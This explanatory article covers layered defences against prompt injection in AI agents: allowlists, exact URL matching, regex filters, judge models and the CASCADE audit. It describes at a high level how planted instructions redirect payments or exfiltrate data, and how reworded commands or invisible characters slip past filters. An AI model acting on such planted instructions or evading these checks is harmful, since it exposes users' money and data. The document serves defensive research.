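Keeping the secret out of the prompt is safer against a deliberate attacker, and Deep and colleagues also recommend it. A separate program can hold the database password and log in when the model requests a search. The model then can't reveal the password in any form, though an attacker might still get it to request the wrong search.

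Changing the form of the text doesn't help an attacker when a rule allows only exact matches. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes such a rule. When an agent opens a web address, the site receives the whole address, so an attacker may try to make the agent add private data to it. OpenAI's agents open an address automatically only if a web crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address with a user's private data newly added is very unlikely to be in its records. Encoding the data differently produces another address that doesn't match. A failed match lets text through a blocklist, but here the agent must find another page or show the user a warning.

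OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites instead. Such a list can fail because many reputable sites redirect visitors, so the agent may end up on an unlisted site. It would also produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, which users might learn to click through. Matching whole addresses can still produce such warnings, since a legitimate page may be missing from the crawler's records if it is new or private. OpenAI also points out that a match doesn't make the page's contents trustworthy.

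### Misusing a permitted action

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents the case for allowlisting actions as a theorem. If an agent can act only through a fixed set of action types, and an ordinary program correctly checks every action, then no text can make the agent carry out an action that the program denies. The model may still propose the action, but the program will block it.

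The theorem assumes that every action goes through the check and that the program recognises actions however they are worded. Claude Code's deny rules on command text don't meet the second condition. They are exact, but they check wording, so a reworded command can get past them.

Even a well-enforced list can block legitimate work that its author didn't foresee. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email with a file from an online drive. The agent may have to search the drive first, which it can't do if the list allows only reading and sending email. Permitting searches for every task would solve this, but it would also let an attacker use them to find private documents. The operator could ask a person to approve each unlisted action, but users accept the vast majority of such requests, so their approval may offer little protection.

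An attacker can also misuse an action that the allowlist has to permit. In another of their examples, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker plants a message instructing it to send the same amount to a different account. The agent uses the permitted payment tool and stays within the budget, so neither an allowlist of tools nor a spending cap stops the payment.

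ToolFence therefore checks the details of each action as well as its type. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into specific permissions, such as one payment of $100 to the recipient named in that bill. An ordinary program then compares every proposed action with these permissions. It rejects the planted account number because it came from the wrong source, and it rejects a second payment because the first used up the budget. If the agent needs an unplanned step, a separate language model can grant a new permission. This makes the system more flexible, but it again relies on a judgement that may be wrong.

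In the developers' tests with the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, the simulated office assistant, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. The agent completed 2.0 percentage points fewer tasks when there was no attack, and a measured sample of tasks took 1.63 times as long. Attacks outside that test can still succeed. If a scammer forges the bill itself and the treasurer asks the agent to pay it, the payment goes through because the account number comes from the right file and the amount matches the request.

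## Why filters are used as one layer among several

Operators combine several checks because one may catch a message that another misses. For example, if a forged bill can pass a charity's payment checks, the charity might still catch it earlier, if its email filter flags the sender, or later, if the treasurer phones the supplier. How much the combination helps depends on how often the checks miss the same messages.

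### Multiplying the misses

Suppose the charity has three layers: a word filter that misses 30% of scams, a classifier that misses 20% and a sender check that misses 10%. A scam gets through only if all three miss it. If the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%, of scams get through. The sender check, the best single layer, would let through 10% on its own.

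The 0.6% applies to a single attempt. If a scammer makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.994^500, or about 95%. On average, the first success takes about 167 attempts, which a program can make easily but would be a lot of work to type by hand.

False alarms increase with every layer. Suppose each of the three layers wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, and their errors are independent. If any layer can block a message, together they would block about 3% of harmless emails (1 − 0.99^3). The charity could instead block a message only when at least two layers flag it. False alarms would then fall to about 0.03%, but the share of missed scams would rise from 0.6% to 9.8%, which is hardly better than the sender check alone.

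### When layers fail together

Two layers that each miss 20% of attacks miss 4% together if their failures are independent. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they miss 20% together, and the second layer adds nothing. For anything in between, let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 for independent failures. Then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

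If two layers each miss 20% of attacks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, both layers miss 12% of attacks, three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

A rare cause that defeats several layers at once can matter more than all their independent failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, makes this point about protective barriers in general. Suppose two layers each fail 1% of the time independently, so that both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a common cause also defeats both in 0.5% of attacks, the total rises to 0.51%, about fifty times as high. Reducing either layer's own 1% failure rate would then make almost no difference to the total.

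One common reason layers fail together is that nobody has normalised the text. If the charity passes the raw email to both its word filter and its classifier, a single invisible character can defeat both. Another is shared training data, since two classifiers trained on the same public collection of attacks may have learned the same telltale phrases. Layers are less likely to fail together if they use different kinds of evidence.

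| Layer | What it checks | How an attack can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sender reputation | The record of the address or domain | The scammer takes over a real supplier's account |
| Account history | What the account has done before | The scammer buys an old account |
| Tool permissions | The action that an agent proposes | The attack misuses a permitted action |
| Output check | The model's answer | The answer carries the harmful content in altered form |
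| Human review | Whatever the reviewer has time to read | A busy reviewer approves it |

Microsoft's other layers could flag nearly all of the emails with invisible characters because many of those layers didn't depend on the spelling of the text. But layers that use different evidence can still fail together. For example, a scammer who takes over a supplier's email account defeats both the sender check and the account history. Even an independent layer is useless if it acts too late, such as a payment check that runs after the bank has sent the money.

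### Rules and judges on the same actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often real layers fail together. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and the layers were supposed to block 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 regexes that checked the text of each action. The others were judges, which are language models that decide whether to allow an action.

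The regexes missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% that both actually missed. A second judge also missed 10.5% on its own. If the two judges had failed independently, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%.

Yang also converts joint miss rates into the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

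n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate of one layer)

The average here is the geometric mean. The two judges together were worth about 1.3 independent layers (n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105)), so the second judge added about a third of a layer. A stricter count treats passing an action to a person as a miss. On that count, all four judges together were worth 1.65 layers. The regexes combined with any one judge were worth at least 1.86 layers. Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help.

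Some of the overlap between judges arises because certain actions are hard for any model to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimates that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found a similar effect with jailbreaks. Controlling for how readily the unprotected model answered each request removed most of the correlation between pairs of safeguards. Training two classifiers on different mixes of data wouldn't remove this kind of overlap.

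These results support combining a regex filter with a language model, but they don't prove that the two fail independently. Few actions got past both, so the estimates are uncertain, and nobody adapted the actions to evade the defences. The regexes also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a third collection, which mostly involved cloud systems that the rules didn't cover. On such material, the regexes would let through about half of the dangerous actions that the language model missed, even if the two failed independently.

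### The Model Context Protocol audit

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to external tools, such as databases and calendars. An attacker can plant instructions in a tool's description or in the data the tool returns. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined the individual decisions of CASCADE, their own layered defence against such attacks. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented results from the rule engine alone as results for the whole system. The current version uses new runs from August 29 and corrects this and several other errors.

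The rule engine matches each of its 93 regexes against the original text, a normalised version, a version with repeated characters shortened and a lower-case version. To produce the normalised version, the program replaces lookalike characters and leetspeak, and decodes Base64 and six other encodings. The full pipeline adds a component that compares the input's meaning with 565 reference texts, and can also send uncertain cases to a local copy of the language model Llama 3 for review. The pipeline then allows the request, blocks it or refers it to a person.

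Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran three set-ups on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts. "Flagged" in the table means blocked or referred.

| Set-up | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks blocked | Harmless texts blocked | All texts referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 regexes alone | 61.1% | 6.0% | 61.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Pipeline without Llama 3 | 94.8% | 11.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 68.5% |
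| Pipeline with Llama 3 | 94.8% | 11.7% | 42.3% | 4.7% | 38.6% |

The pipeline without Llama 3 had a recall of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, but the recall includes attacks referred to a person, while the false positive rate leaves out harmless texts that were referred. The pipeline blocked only 51 of the 5,000 texts and referred 3,424, which would take 57 hours to check at one minute each. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer attacks than this test, which would reduce referrals, but the pipeline also referred about 10% of the harmless texts.

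The pipeline used a different set of rules from the 93 regexes, so the table's difference in recall, a third of all attacks, doesn't show the effect of adding layers to those regexes. The pipeline's rules flagged 83.5% of attacks and 52.7% of harmless texts. The later stages cleared 750 of the 801 harmless texts that these rules had flagged, but flagged 127 others. Their main contribution was therefore to correct false alarms. They could do this because a flag from the rules wasn't final, whereas in the charity's example any layer could block a message by itself.

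The blocking rules didn't work as documented either. The pipeline was supposed to block a request when its score reached a threshold, but it did so only among the first 48 requests. The component that set the thresholds began supplying different ones after a warm-up period. The pipeline blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred identical copies that arrived later.

Every later block in the run without Llama 3 came from a filter meant for the model's answers. The test contained no answers, so the program gave this filter the first 100 characters of the input. It blocked 27 texts, 23 of them harmless. One of the harmless texts, a question about resetting a forgotten password, contained a word on the filter's list.

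Llama 3 reviewed about a third of the requests and took 2.5 seconds for each, which cut the system's speed from 83.6 requests a second to 1.2. Its reviews turned 1,492 referrals to human reviewers into blocks, 49 of them for harmless texts. It also recommended allowing 93 requests, but another rule prevented the pipeline from following any of these recommendations. The reviews therefore shortened the queue for human reviewers without changing which texts the system flagged.

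The test texts made detection too easy. Almost two-thirds were another text placed inside one of five fixed templates, four used only for attacks and one only for harmless text. A program that checked only the template would have caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms, doing better than the 93 regexes. On distinct texts without templates, the pipeline's recall fell to 85.8% and its false positive rate rose to 21.1%.

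Outsiders couldn't have reconstructed the system from its published settings. The code contained four possible values for the referral threshold, and the installation files used one that the recorded scores contradict. When Llama 3 reviewed identical texts, the verdicts differed in 23 of 360 groups.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turn these problems into a ten-item checklist. They ask developers to publish the number of requests blocked, referred and allowed, the output of each layer for every test text, the score and threshold behind each decision, and the results of a baseline that reads only the templates. The exact percentages matter less, because CASCADE's developers had tuned it on the same texts and did not test it against adaptive attackers. But totals alone would have hidden most of these errors, and developers of other layered defences usually publish little more than totals.

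### Cheap checks first

Operators usually run the checks that use the least compute first, so that fewer messages reach the ones that use more. Let c₁ and c₂ be the compute that the first and second checks use per message, and f the share of messages that the first one blocks. Running them in order uses c₁ + (1 − f) × c₂ per message on average, which is less than running the second check alone if f is greater than c₁/c₂.

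Ahmed and colleagues measured 2.1 milliseconds for patterns and 18.4 for a classifier. At those speeds, running the patterns first saves time only if they block more than 11% of messages. That is plausible for email, where spam is common, but not for a chatbot with few attackers. In CASCADE, where 93 regexes run before a review by Llama 3, the regexes would make up for their own running time by blocking about one request in 4,000.

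The order of the layers can also affect the results, because some layers rewrite the prompt before the next one receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the same components in a different order form a different system, which needs its own test.

A known-pattern filter saves computation. It also stops people who copy a well-known attack without changing it, and it may catch an attack that a language model misses. In Yang's test, adding the regexes to three judges caught more of the dangerous actions they had missed than adding a fourth judge did. The regexes caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22 on the stricter count, summed over the four possible groups of three judges.

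A filter also produces logs that help operators notice an attack in progress. Ahmed and colleagues' system records the session, the layer, the rule or method triggered, the action taken and the time. It raises an alarm if one session triggers several checks within a few messages, or if the share of sessions that trigger a check rises well above normal. The second alarm can reveal a campaign spread over many accounts, even if each account sends only one suspicious message.

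Finally, the filter makes scammers work harder if they choose their wording without regard to it. The charity's other two layers would miss 2% of scams on their own, so a scammer would need 50 attempts on average without the word filter, compared with 167 with it. Someone who knows the word list can write every message to avoid it, which brings the average back to 50. The charity should therefore assume 50 attempts when it decides how much damage the other layers must prevent.

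### Maintaining the rules

When a new evasion gets through, the quickest fix is to add a rule that matches it. To avoid making the rule too narrow or too broad, the administrator can collect several versions of the scam and look for a feature they share that harmless messages lack.

Each new rule also needs a test on harmless text, because small error rates add up. If 200 rules each flag one harmless message in 10,000, and their false alarms don't overlap, together they flag about 2% of harmless messages. To show with 95% confidence that a rule flags fewer than one harmless message in 1,000, an operator needs to test it on about 3,000 harmless messages and get no false alarms. The sample should come from the operator's own users and include messages that previous rules wrongly blocked.

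Old rules keep causing false alarms after the attack they were written for has disappeared, so administrators also have to retire some. Counting how often each rule matches isn't enough to choose which ones. Yang tested an extra set of rules for cloud systems that reduced the regex layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the groups of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, yet it caught a few that the judges let through. To find out what a rule contributes, an administrator can replay old messages with the rule turned off and check what gets past the whole system.

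An administrator can keep a retired rule running without letting it block anything, in case the attack returns. SpamAssassin's users found that some attacks did return after several months. Running the rule takes little computation and gives the administrator a record of new matches.

Automated repair was already promising in 2024. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well developers could defend a system after observing only a few successful jailbreaks. They gave a language model one example of each type of attack and had it write up to 1,000 similar ones, which they used in five defense methods. In one, a language model wrote regexes and revised them until they matched the attacks but few known harmless prompts. Another retrained a classifier guard on the examples.

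After a single example of each attack type, the regexes reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, and the retrained guard reduced it more than 240-fold. On altered versions of the attacks, which neither method had been given, the guard still achieved more than a 15-fold reduction, while the regexes lost much more of their effectiveness. Generating extra examples cut the guard's average miss rate across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3% and roughly halved the regexes' rate.

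Peng and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary questions to ChatGPT. All five caused some additional refusals, and the retrained guard caused the fewest. The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't show what would happen if attackers adapted to the new defence. Rapid response also requires someone to notice the first successful attacks, and it comes too late if a single success can do serious harm.

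Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers followed the 2024 study in 2025. Their training data starts from written rules, so developers don't have to wait for a successful attack. The two approaches work together because developers can use a new jailbreak to find variants missing from the training data.

How quickly a filter is repaired still depends on the organisation. Ahmed and colleagues propose retraining their classifier every month with attacks and false alarms that people have confirmed. That is slow compared with Loren Wilton's estimate that a newly posted spam rule lost most of its value within 16 hours. A temporary regex can block a new attack in the meantime, provided someone removes it once the retrained classifier catches that attack.

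### Official guidance

OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks to applications built on language models. In a post dated December 8, 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained why it expects the problem to last. The post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

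Language models have no equivalent protection. They process the developer's instructions and an untrusted email as one text and don't enforce a boundary between the two. Developers can label the email as data, but the model may still follow an instruction in it.

The centre therefore advises developers to treat a model as a "confusable deputy", according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. A deputy is a program that acts with someone else's authority, which an attacker can use by confusing the program. Developers should design the rest of the system to limit the damage if the model's output is compromised. In the charity's case, the payment limit and the agent's permissions limit the damage.

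### False confidence

Critics of layering argue that several weak layers can be worse than admitting that a system is exposed, because an operator with seven safeguards may give an agent access to more money or private data than an operator with one, even if six of the seven do almost nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar result when they tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected language model from 2023, using an automated attacker that knew about each defence. Without any safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. A guard model reduced this to 3%, and another safeguard reduced it to 65%. The success rates with the other five were statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no safeguard. Even the guard model let through 19% of attacks from a different automated attacker that had about a thirtieth as much computation available.

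The weak layers still added to the false refusals. The full set of safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from testing each safeguard alone. Many of these prompts resembled harmful requests, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Wherever enough attacks succeeded to allow a comparison, more also got through than estimated from the separate tests.

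The best reply to the critics is to test each layer alone and then all of them together. The separate tests show which layers do nothing, while the combined test measures the whole system that the operator relies on. Ahmed and colleagues did both with 284 attacks and three language models. Their input layer checks the user's message with patterns and a classifier. The context layer labels each passage by its source and scans retrieved documents, and the output layer checks the model's answer.

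| Active layers | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

If each layer reduced the remaining attacks by the same proportion as it did alone, all three together would leave about 17%. The actual figure was lower, at 11.3%, perhaps because the layers catch attacks that arrive by different routes. For example, the context layer can catch an instruction hidden in a document, which the input layer can't.

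The false positive rates are harder to believe. The input layer alone flagged 5.1% of harmless questions, and it receives the same questions when the other layers are active. Since those layers can't cancel its decision, all three together should flag at least 5.1%, but the reported rate is 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the context layer stopping attacks before they reach the output check, but that can't lower the false positive rate, which is measured on questions that contain no attacks.

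Their attacks were also fixed in advance, so the table shows how the layers combine against attackers who don't adapt. Adaptive tests of a full system are harder to run well. When several layers can block a message and testers learn only that it failed, they may find no successful attack in a short test because they had too little feedback. Telling them which layer blocked each attempt makes the test more demanding. The operator can then repeat the test with one layer removed at a time, and drop any layer whose removal changes only the number of false alarms.
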